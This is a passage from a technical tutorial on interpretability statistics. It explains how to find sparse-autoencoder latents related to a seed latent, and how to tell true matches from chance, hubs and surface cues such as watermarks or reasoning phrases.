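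In a real model, J varies from input to input. A similar limit still holds, but its activation similarity has to give more weight to inputs on which the two directions strongly affect the output. The linear approximation can also fail when an ablation is large. For example, if the output is z + 10z³ and the ablation moves z from 0 to −1, the slope at 0 predicts a change of −1, but the actual change is −11. The linearised score is therefore better for choosing which candidates to ablate than for replacing the ablation.

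### Encoder and decoder weights

The cosine between two encoder rows takes less compute than activation similarity but is an imperfect substitute for it, even though the encoder determines when a latent is active. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask prefer to compare decoder directions. They follow an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that training shapes each encoder row both to detect its own feature and to avoid interference from other features, while the decoder direction defines what the latent does to later layers.

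Two latents can have similar decoder directions but nearly opposite encoder rows. For example, the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. To read the first feature without responding to the second, the first encoder row must be perpendicular to the second decoder direction, so it points along (0.6, −0.8). By the same reasoning, the second row points along (0, 1). The cosine between the encoder rows is therefore −0.8.

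Trained SAEs show the same tendency more weakly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper on text embeddings, reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and lower values for latents with close neighbours. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. The values for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B are well below those for Gemma.

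Whether encoder and decoder cosines agree also depends on where the two latents come from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs from two training runs and found a strong correlation between the two cosines. When a latent's encoder match differed from its decoder match, both cosines were usually low. They counted a latent as shared only if the two matches were the same and had a cosine of at least 0.7, and 42 per cent of latents passed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar test of both cosines.

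Encoder and decoder similarity agree less within one dictionary. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, Zhang and Wang found an average encoder cosine of only 0.43 for the latents that account for the most activation, and 0.66 for the rest. Training helps explain this. Two latents with the same encoder row are active on the same inputs, so an SAE can make its representation sparser by merging them into one latent that adds the sum of their directions. Merging latents that share only a decoder direction has no such benefit. A test that requires both cosines to be high would reject the pair for "the" and "whose", which had an encoder cosine of 0.21, so it suits a search for near-copies better than a search for everything related to the seed.

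A latent's decoder direction can match a feature even if the latent never responds to that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model with known features, 22 of which the model represented well. Each of the 22 matched a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained SAE. Some of these failures came from pairs of features that point in exactly opposite directions. A latent's decoder direction then lies on the same line as both features, but the latent can be active for only one of them. A search should therefore keep the sign of the cosine.

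### Centred and uncentred scores

Activation similarity, as defined above, is an uncentred cosine. The Pearson correlation is a common alternative that first subtracts each latent's average activation:

$$r(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_j-\bar f_j)(f_k-\bar f_k)\big]}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_k}$$

Here the bars denote averages and σ the standard deviations. On the five inputs in the example, the seed's correlation with A is 0.69, compared with an uncentred score of 0.8. Its correlation with B is −0.51, because B is active on exactly the inputs where the seed is not. Most of the difference between the correlations and the uncentred scores comes from using so few inputs. If the sample also contained 995 inputs on which no latent was active, the correlations would be 0.80 and −0.002, almost the same as the uncentred scores.

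The choice between uncentred cosine and correlation matters for latents that are active most of the time. Suppose one latent has activations of 5, 6, 5 and 6 on four inputs, and another has 5, 5, 6 and 6. Their uncentred cosine is 0.99 because both are always strongly active. Their correlation is 0 because knowing whether one is at 5 or 6 doesn't help predict the other. Two unrelated latents that are either on or off, each active on a quarter of inputs, have an uncentred cosine of 0.25 and a correlation of 0. If the seed is active on a large share of tokens, correlation is the safer choice.

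Neither score gives extra weight to a latent's strongest activations, which people usually look at when they interpret it. Extreme-activation distance focuses on them by comparing how components respond to the inputs that activate them most.

### Written descriptions

To compare two latents by their descriptions, a researcher has a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most, converts the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, and computes their cosine similarity. SemanticLens uses a similar method without descriptions, averaging the vectors of the images that activate each component most.

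Zhang and Wang compared description similarity with decoder cosine for 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs. The rank correlation, which shows how similarly the two measures order the pairs, was 0.42. It was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, so the relation is consistent, but it is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

Some of the looseness comes from the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose show a pair of latents with a cosine of 0.97 whose descriptions are both about adverbs of frequency, such as "often". In another pair, with a cosine of 0.44, one latent's description mentions abbreviated references in legal citations, while the other's is just "punctuation marks". The second description was also a poor predictor of which texts activated its latent. Paulo and Belrose chose their low-similarity examples to have one good description and one poor one, so the contrast exaggerates the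 typical difference. But vague descriptions are still a risk for searches, because one can match hundreds of latents that have little in common.

Descriptions based on activating texts also leave out how a latent affects the output. But they let researchers compare components of different kinds, or in different layers or models, whose vectors are not directly comparable.

### How far the measures agree in practice

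Bussmann and Leask give the best-known argument for relying on decoder cosine alone. They compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and found that, for similar latents, decoder cosine correlated highly with a measure of how often the latents are active on the same data, and took much less computation. In one pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99, both latents were strongly active on the word "with" and raised similar logits.

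They also tested whether latents with a high decoder cosine carry the same information. They took each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents and added it separately to an SAE with 768. Of the 657 latents that had no counterpart in the smaller SAE with a cosine above 0.7, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 that had one, only 281 did, mostly because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. This is good evidence that a high decoder cosine usually indicates overlapping content. But the reported agreement between decoder cosine and activations applies to latents that are already similar, so it is weaker evidence that decoder cosine can find every latent that is active with the seed.

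The measures can differ widely in scale. In a later study, Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 64 latents, on a tiny model trained on children's stories. Only about 1 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. By activation similarity, 29 per cent reached the same threshold on stories about families and 31 per cent on stories about animals. Part of the gap is probably due to the quarter of latents that are active on every token, since their activations inevitably overlap. When the latents were matched one to one, the average uncentred cosine was 0.57 and the average correlation was 0.48.

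*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares training runs of SAEs on the image model CLIP. In one type of SAE, matched latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.69 and an average activation cosine across images of 0.65, but an average activation correlation of only 0.28. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore stricter on some measures than on others, and a researcher who changes the measure has to set the threshold again.

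Decoder cosine is least reliable for finding latents that contribute to the seed. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent already in the residual stream and a latent in the next layer's update together activate a third latent. They ablated the update latent and counted the effect as strong if the third latent changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88 per cent of the 38,125 strong cases, neither contributing latent had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the third. The figure was 54 per cent in a partial test on Gemma 3 4B. A high cosine was still a useful sign of a strong effect, which occurred in 70 per cent of cases where the update latent had a high cosine with the third, compared with 14.5 per cent of all cases tested.

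### Cost, and which measure to use

Decoder cosine needs only the SAE's weights. Comparing a seed with 80,000 latents takes 80,000 inner products, which takes less than a second. Activation similarity needs a large sample of text, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) points out, and rare latents need an even larger one. A latent that is active on one token in a million yields about 100 activations in 100 million tokens. The sample also has to suit the purpose, since two latents can be active together in news articles and separately in code. Descriptions need at least one call to a language model per latent, but other researchers can reuse them.

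Causal similarity takes the most compute to measure. Ablating 80,000 latents on 100 inputs each takes 8 million extra runs of the later layers. If the output of interest is a single number, such as the difference between two logits, one backward pass per input gives the linearised effects of all the latents. But two effects on a single number can only have the same sign or opposite signs, so comparing them is much weaker evidence of whether two latents do the same job than comparing their effects across all the logits.

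| Question about the seed | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| Which latents add nearly the same vector to the activations? | Decoder cosine |
| Which components respond to the same inputs? | Activation similarity, centred if the seed is often active |
| Which components change the output in the same way on the same inputs? | Causal similarity |
| Which directions would have the same effect if added in the same place? | The effects of adding each decoder direction |
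| Which components in another layer or model concern the same subject? | Similarity of descriptions, followed by a check on activations |

These measures score one pair at a time. To compare whole dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues combine the scores into a transport plan, which can divide one latent among several counterparts. For a search from a single seed, a sensible approach is to rank the latents separately by decoder cosine and by activation similarity, then keep the top of each list. Keeping only latents that score well on both would discard a shard such as the "whose" latent, and averaging the two scores could rank it below latents that are mediocre on both. If 200 candidates remain, ablating each on 100 inputs takes 20,000 runs instead of 8 million.

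## Telling a match from a coincidence

A search always ranks some latent first, and the more latents it covers, the higher the top score will be by chance. To set a threshold, a researcher needs to know how high a score chance alone can produce.

### The best of many random directions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the angles between them approach a bell curve centred on 90 degrees. Their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a single random direction has a cosine above 0.1 with the seed only about 3 times in 1,000.

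A search compares the seed with N directions. The chance that any one of them has a cosine above t is roughly e^(−nt²/2), so the expected number above t is N times that. The largest cosine lies near the point where this number falls to one:

$$N e^{-n t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, gives the same formula for the overlap between a neuron's random starting weights and the nearest of many hidden features. For N = 32,768 and n = 768 it gives 0.16, slightly more than the 0.15 from a more exact calculation. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents:

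| Latents searched | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 32,768 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In early work on SAEs, researchers trained dictionaries of 1,024 and 8,192 latents on 128-dimensional activations, then recorded the highest cosine similarity between each latent in the smaller dictionary and any latent in the larger one. The scores peaked near 0.3 and near 1. Both dictionaries had learned the latents in the upper peak. Random vectors produced almost the same distribution of scores below 0.5, so a score in the lower peak was little evidence that two latents were related.

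In a larger space, the same cosine can be above chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the two GPT-2 dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask stitched together, and shows a latent whose nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of about 0.3 with it. The chance level for 768 directions in 768 dimensions is 0.13, so these neighbours probably share something with the latent, though not necessarily the property of interest.

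### Why real dictionaries exceed the formula

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly through the space, but those in trained dictionaries are not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and sorted latents by how often they reappeared in other training runs. The directions of latents that almost always reappeared effectively filled about 80 per cent of the dimensions, compared with about 60 per cent for latents that almost never did. Confining 32,768 random directions to 60 per cent of 768 dimensions would raise the chance level from 0.16 to 0.21.

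Many latents may also share one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few extremely large activations put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Some SAEs rebuild this direction from several latents that each point partly along it. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is well above chance, even though they have nothing else in common.

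Only about 1 per cent of live latents were of this kind, but in the worst-affected models they dominated the list of latents whose ablation did the most damage. A researcher who picks a seed for its large effect may therefore pick one of them. Delisle and Tan matched the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 SAEs across training runs, then removed the first principal component from both directions in each pair. The remaining vectors had an average cosine of 0.165, close to chance. Removing this component before ranking the candidates is a sensible precaution.

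Related latents can also raise the scores. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the median cosine among 22 latents for words that begin with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. It was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. A threshold that suits one dictionary may therefore be wrong for another, even for the same family of properties.

### Building a null baseline

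The formula can underestimate the chance level, so it is safer to measure it. For decoder cosine, a researcher can draw a set of random vectors, one for each latent in the dictionary, with the same mean and covariance as the real decoder directions so that they keep any shared direction. The researcher then records the highest cosine between the seed and any vector in the set. After repeating this with 1,000 sets, a reasonable threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. For comparisons between models, the researcher can randomly rotate one dictionary instead.

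For activation similarity, the researcher can pair the seed's activations on one document with the candidates' activations on another. This preserves the usual patterns in each but removes any real connection between them. The researcher should first cut the documents to equal lengths, then shuffle whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

When the seeds are labelled examples, the simplest baseline comes from shuffling the labels. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding informative features of DNA and RNA sequences, shuffles them 100,000 times and keeps the best result over all features from each shuffle. A feature passes only if it does better than most of these best results. If b of B shuffles do at least as well as the feature, its p-value is

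$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

which can never be zero. The system also reports how many features a shuffled run would pass at the same threshold, divided by the number that the real run passes. If a search returns 40 latents and a typical shuffled search returns 4, about a tenth of the 40 are probably false matches.

A permutation test has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle of the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) tests this by choosing among eight prediction methods on data with no real signal. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the best method gave a false positive 24 per cent of the time. Repeating the choice in every shuffle reduced this to 4 per cent. With thousands of latents to search, the same mistake has far more chances to produce a false positive.

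Shuffling also needs enough examples. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within matched pairs and records a result as untestable if there are fewer than eight distinct pairs. Eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. With four pairs there are only 16 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 level.

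For tests that involve a latent's effect, another control is to shuffle the decoder directions among the latents, as Chanin (2026) did for one control SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Each latent is then active on the same inputs as before but adds another latent's direction. A score that stays high after this shuffle cannot depend on the link between when a latent is active and which direction it adds. Chanin also ran several standard evaluations five times on an unchanged SAE. One score, which depends on ablating the 50 latents that matter most to a probe, had a standard deviation of 23 per cent of its mean, so small differences in such a score are not enough to rank one candidate above another.

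### Few true matches among a million latents

Rare errors can outnumber the correct matches, as in the earlier example with 12 million latents, so a test has to be very strict when true relatives are few. Suppose a dictionary of a million latents contains 50 true relatives of the seed. A test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of the rest:

| | Latents | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
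| True relatives | 50 | 45 |
| Others | 999,950 | about 1,000 |

Only 45 of about 1,045 results are right, a precision of 4.3 per cent. A true relative is 900 times more likely to pass the test than another latent is (0.9 / 0.001), but before the test there were about 20,000 other latents for every relative. To reach 90 per cent precision with the same recall, the test could pass only 5 of the other latents, or one in 200,000.

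A second test can remove most of the false matches if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 40 of the 45 relatives and only 1 of the 1,000 false matches. But if half of the false matches share a surface cue that leads both tests to accept them, about 500 remain and precision is only about 7 per cent. This is a reason to follow a search by decoder cosine with a different kind of measure.

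### Hubs

Some components, called hubs, are near neighbours of many others, so they turn up in searches from unrelated seeds. If you list the 10 nearest neighbours of every latent in a dictionary, the average latent appears on exactly 10 lists, but a hub may appear on hundreds. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, count a point as a hub if it appears on at least 100 such lists.

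A hub is a point that is the nearest neighbour of many others. Hubs form easily in high dimensions because distances become nearly equal. In an example with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, Nielsen and colleagues found most near 25 and none below 20. A point slightly closer than the others to the centre of the data can then become a hub without being close to any of them. Nielsen and colleagues also compared the vectors that five language models use for output tokens, and found that most of the top hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces.

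A hub isn't always a mistake, though. Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs among the models' next-token predictions, but these were common words that were often correct. In a dictionary, a latent for nouns might likewise neighbour many others because it really is related to them. It would still be a poor result for a search starting from a latent for bridges.

One correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), lowers the scores of components that have many close neighbours. *MINER* (2026) uses it to match captions with photographs. Applied to a seed s and a candidate c, it is

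$$\mathrm{CSLS}(s,c) = 2\cos(s,c) - r(s) - r(c)$$

where r is the average cosine between a component and its k nearest neighbours. Suppose r(s) is 0.42. A hub with a cosine of 0.50 to the seed and an r of 0.60 gets a score of −0.02. Another candidate has a cosine of only 0.45, but its r is 0.40, so its score is 0.08 and it moves ahead of the hub. In MINER, the results were much the same for k = 5, 10 or 20.

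Mutual proximity instead uses ranks. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) computes it as the share of all items that are farther from both members of a pair than the two are from each other:

$$\mathrm{MP}(s,c) = \frac{\left|\{j : d_{sj} > d_{sc}\} \cap \{j : d_{cj} > d_{cs}\}\right|}{N}$$

Here d is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine. A hub may be closer to the seed than 99 per cent of latents are. But if 40 per cent of latents are closer to the hub than the seed is, the pair's mutual proximity is at most 0.6. A stricter rule is to accept only mutual nearest neighbours.

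Both corrections favour relationships that hold in both directions. *GICDM* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that they consistently improve nearest-neighbour classification. It also notes that the number of comparisons required by local methods such as CSLS grows with the square of the number of items. A million latents would need a trillion comparisons, but a search from one seed can avoid most of them by correcting only its shortlist, which takes 200 million comparisons for 200 candidates.

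A step that needs less computation is to subtract the average vector from every direction and rescale the results to length 1. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tests this and other corrections on vectors for texts, with random points as a baseline. After the corrections, the number of neighbour lists that included each text was closer to that baseline, but one correction, mutual proximity, still left some large hubs, which are texts that appear on very many lists.

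These corrections can also remove true matches. If a dictionary splits the seed's property into 20 very similar latents, each has many close neighbours, so CSLS lowers all their scores. The corrections matter less when the threshold is high. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing each latent only one partner left the set of matches between training runs almost unchanged, though Paulo and Belrose found latents whose closest counterpart already had another partner. It is therefore worth counting how many other latents have a candidate among their nearest neighbours, and inspecting the candidate before discarding it.

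### False discovery rates and knockoffs

A threshold based on the best score from each shuffle is meant to prevent even one false match. A researcher who plans to test the candidates further can usually accept a few, and can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the selected latents. With control at q = 0.1, false matches make up at most 10 per cent of the selected latents on average.

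The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values to limit the expected share of false matches among the selected latents to q. It sorts the p-values of all m latents, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and selects the k latents with the smallest p-values. To select 50 latents from a million at q = 0.1, the 50th p-value must be at most 0.000005. This takes about 200,000 shuffles if the p-values come from counting shuffles for each latent separately. The standard guarantee depends on how the latents are correlated.

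Knockoffs take the correlations into account by comparing every latent with an artificial counterpart. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applied them to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, to look for latents related to whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

1. **Reduce the number of latents.** The method has to estimate how all the latents vary together, which is difficult if there are more latents than examples. Enkhbayar had 4,096 sentences, so he kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768.
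2. **Make a knockoff of each latent.** A knockoff is an artificial list of activations. Knockoffs must have the same correlations among themselves as the originals, and each must be related to the other latents in the same way as its original. Enkhbayar made them without using the labels.
3. **Fit one classifier to both sets.** He trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs together.
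4. **Compare each latent with its knockoff.** If the classifier gives latent j the weight β and its knockoff the weight β̃, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

5. **Choose the threshold.** Take the size of each nonzero score, ignoring its sign, as a trial value t. Let n₊(t) be the number of latents with scores of at least t, and n₋(t) the number with scores of −t or less. Select every latent with a score of at least τ, the smallest trial value for which

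$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q$$

The rule works because an irrelevant latent is as likely to do worse than its knockoff as to do better. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents score at least t. Suppose 30 latents score at least 0.2 and 3 score −0.2 or less. The ratio at t = 0.2 is (1 + 3)/30 = 0.13, which is too high for q = 0.1. If 20 latents score at least 0.3 and 1 scores −0.3 or less, the ratio at t = 0.3 is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, which is low enough. The threshold is then 0.3, provided no smaller value of t qualifies.

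Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio cannot fall to 0.1 unless at least 10 latents pass, even if no latent has a negative score. At a target rate of 0.1, the method selects either at least 10 latents or none, so it is unsuitable for finding three or four close relatives of a seed.

Of the 512 latents, 129 passed Enkhbayar's threshold of 0.158. A rate of 0.1 permits about 13 false matches among them, but nobody can tell which ones. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false, but the method doesn't guarantee this for a single run, because the rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure.

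He also concludes that the other 75 per cent of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. That does not follow, because a relevant latent can fail the test when there is too little data. Knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict the label once all the others are known, so, like sparse probes, they can miss latents that are near-copies of each other.

The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with approximately the same averages and covariances as the real activations. But a latent's activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, unlike Gaussian values. One of his top latents was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, so its knockoff was a poor imitation. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than 10 per cent, and the study did not check this using latents known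 to be irrelevant.

### Testing candidates on fresh data

Luck inflates the top scores in a ranking most when there are few examples. Suppose a researcher takes 32,768 latents that are unrelated to a property and ranks them by AUC on 20 positive and 20 negative examples. If the latents' activations vary independently and have few ties, the best AUC will be about 0.87. With 1,000 examples of each kind, it will be about 0.55. In both cases, the top-ranked latent's expected AUC on new examples is 0.5.

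In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure what happened when they changed the latents' activations, so the selection prompts could not inflate the measured effects.

Fresh data also make the statistics easier, because only the shortlist needs testing. Suvorikova and colleagues show how to compute confidence intervals for a list of comparisons chosen in advance or on independent data. With a correction like theirs, being 95 per cent confident in all the intervals at once requires a margin of about 3.7 standard errors for 200 comparisons and about 5.5 for a million. They count documents, not tokens, as independent observations. Ten thousand tokens from ten documents may provide little more information than ten independent observations.

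In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (July 2026), Guntoro, Dack and colleagues looked for latents in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that were more active on genes for antibiotic resistance. Two latents stood out for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics. The researchers selected the latents and plotted the results on the same dataset, so they describe these links only as candidate associations. The two latents were also more active on short DNA fragments, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers simulated the fragments from genes in the same collection.

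The study tested its resistance probes more strictly, putting each bacterial genome entirely in the training, validation or test set so that a probe could not score well by recognising a genome it had already seen. The best probe had an AUC of 0.977 on the test genomes. A search for latents should split its examples the same way, keeping texts by one author, frames from one video or prompts from one template in the same set.

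A search by decoder cosine uses no examples, so there are none to hold out for testing. The researcher can instead check the candidates' activations on texts that were not used to choose the seed, preferably from a different source. A different source helps because, if every positive image in a collection has the same watermark, a latent for the watermark will pass in both halves of any split.

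## Ruling out matches that share only a surface cue

A candidate can score far above chance, do well on fresh data, and still be a false match if it and the seed respond to the same incidental cue, such as a watermark, a stock phrase or a format.

### Extreme-activation distance

To find out why two components match, a researcher can look at the inputs that activate both. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, built a similarity measure around this idea. Their extreme-activation distance compares components only on the images that activate one or the other most strongly, which are few enough for a person to check. A component here can be a neuron or one of a classifier's outputs, such as its score for "broom". To compare components i and j:

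1. Rescale each component's activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a dataset.
2. Split the dataset into blocks. From each block, take the image that activates i most, then do the same for j.
3. Average both components' activations on i's top images. These two averages form the vector rᵢ. The same two averages on j's top images form rⱼ.
4. Turn the angle between the vectors into a distance:

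$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}{2}}$$

Suppose each of two components averages 6 on its own top images and 3 on the other's. Their vectors are (6, 3) and (3, 6), with a cosine of 36/45 = 0.8 and a distance of 0.32. If each averaged 0 on the other's images, the distance would be 0.71.

Taking one image from each block gives a more varied set than taking only the most activating images. For the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the most activating photograph was from the "dogsled" class, and photographs with snowy backgrounds also scored highly.

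The images that activate a neuron most are misleading if the dataset lacks the thing the neuron detects. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a neuron for *Star Wars*, which ImageNet has no pictures of. They therefore also define a version of their method that replaces the dataset with synthetic images, made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the neuron's activation.

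A further version records the average activations of every component in the layer, not just the two being compared. Across eight ImageNet classifiers, its distances between class outputs had an average correlation of 0.50 with distances based on the meanings of the class names, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary Pearson correlation between activations. Many pairs must still be close for reasons unrelated to what the names mean.

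### Brooms, safes and watermarks

The "zebra" and "lionfish" outputs of ResNet18 were close, and the images that activated both showed that this was because both animals have black and white stripes. The "broom" and "safe" outputs were also close, but brooms and safes look nothing alike, and the images that most activated both outputs had only a watermark in common.

The distance alone can't distinguish these cases from a real resemblance. A component that averages 3 on another component's top images may score about 3 on every image, or 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest. "Broom" and "safe" were strongly active together on only some of the images, so those images had to be examined individually.

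A researcher who wants to find everything in ResNet18 that responds to brooms should discard the "safe" output as a false match. But if they were looking for components that respond to watermarks, the same match, with exactly the same score, would give them two.

Bykov and colleagues also searched for watermark detectors directly. They measured distances among the 512 neurons that feed ResNet18's outputs and flagged about 1 per cent as outliers. The synthetic images for one outlier, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test this neuron, they copied ordinary photographs and changed the copies only by adding a watermark of random Chinese characters. Neuron 154 separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer, and its nearest neighbours had the next-highest AUCs.

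These neighbours are true matches for neuron 154. The paired photographs are good evidence for this because nothing else differed within a pair. The random characters also make it unlikely that the neurons were detecting particular words. When the researchers fed the group's synthetic images back into ResNet18, it mostly predicted five classes, including "broom", which fits the earlier finding.

Such detectors can persist through retraining on a different task. In another classifier, DenseNet121, one neuron detected Latin text with an AUC of 0.84. After the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the neuron still had an AUC of 0.81.

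An outlier search can find watermark detectors only if they are rare, because they don't stand out when much of the layer responds to watermarks. SemanticLens avoids this problem by searching for the word "watermark", but someone has to think of the cue first.

### Words that go with reasoning

Text has surface cues too, and they can be harder to separate from the property being searched for. A model that works through a problem often writes "wait", "first" or "I need to". A latent that detects these phrases will be much more active on reasoning than on other text, even if it represents nothing about the reasoning itself.

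*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests for matches that share only a surface cue. The researchers compared two sets of reasoning texts, one of mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects, with general web text. For each model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest standardised differences in activation. They listed the words and short phrases that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into web text without reasoning. One method put three words at the start of a 64-token passage, while others scattered the words, replaced existing ones or inserted short phrases.

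For each candidate, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and recorded the largest effect among eight such methods. The table gives the range of results across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | At least 0.8 | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
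| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

Inserted words thus raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of candidates. Chance explains few of these cases, even though the researchers kept the best of eight methods, because with 500 passages in each group a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. But a d of 0.2 is still a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with the inserted words would activate the latent more strongly than a passage without them only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a d of 0.8. The range of 23 to 66 per cent therefore better indicates how many candidates the words strongly activate.

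The result also varies between models. On Gemma-2-2B, only one or two candidates in 100 showed a large effect, and about half showed none.

Even where inserting words had larger effects, it did not always account for the whole difference between web text and reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the candidate latents' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 on web text with a few words inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion produced nearly all of the increase in the mean. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that a few very active latents dominated the mean and that the inserted words explained much less of the increase for a typical candidate.

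Part of the problem is that the negatives were general web text, which differs from worked solutions in topic, format and tone as well as in reasoning. The ranking therefore could not separate latents for reasoning from latents for style. The two sets of reasoning texts also produced quite different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists for the same layer had 11 to 32 latents in common. Before any other test, a researcher can draw seeds from two unrelated sources and check which candidates both searches return.

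### Trying to break the remaining candidates

The candidates that did not respond to inserted words might have represented reasoning, so the researchers tested up to 20 of them from each combination. They showed a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the texts and words that activated a latent and asked what the latent detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts without reasoning that fitted its guess, which counted as failures of the latent if they raised its activation above half of its maximum on reasoning texts
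- paraphrases of the latent's top reasoning texts, which counted as failures if activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum

Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after three failures of each kind or after ten rounds. It then judged whether each latent represented reasoning, and rejected all 248 it examined.

One rejected latent was active on first-person instructions for checking tyre pressure and setting an alarm clock, but inactive on an impersonal explanation of how many days four erasers would last at one a day. That explanation still involves division, so the latent evidently depends on phrases such as "I need to" rather than on division.

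Some of the other counterexamples are weaker. In one text without "reasoning", the narrator looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom, which is a kind of practical reasoning. One supposed paraphrase only states that context helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. It contains no steps, so a latent for reasoning should be inactive on it.

The procedure is also strict, since a determined search will find failures for almost any latent. However, the failures do not seem to have been rare. In about three-quarters of the cases for which the paper gives the number of rounds, Gemini found enough failures within two rounds, using at most ten texts of each kind. A result of 0 out of 248 would be easier to interpret alongside the result for latents whose meaning nobody disputes. If the procedure also rejected most of those, the 0 out of 248 would be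 weak evidence about reasoning.

### Responding to words and to something more

A latent can respond both to "wait" and to the reasoning around it. If inserting the word activates the latent, this shows that the word is enough to activate it, but not that the latent ignores everything else. For some properties, the words are most of what the researcher is looking for. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should activate when "Golden Gate Bridge" is inserted into a recipe, so this activation isn't evidence against the match.

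Deciding between these possibilities takes four kinds of text, with and without the cue and with and without the property. Suppose three latents have these average activations:

| Text | Latent for "wait" | Mixed latent | Latent for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
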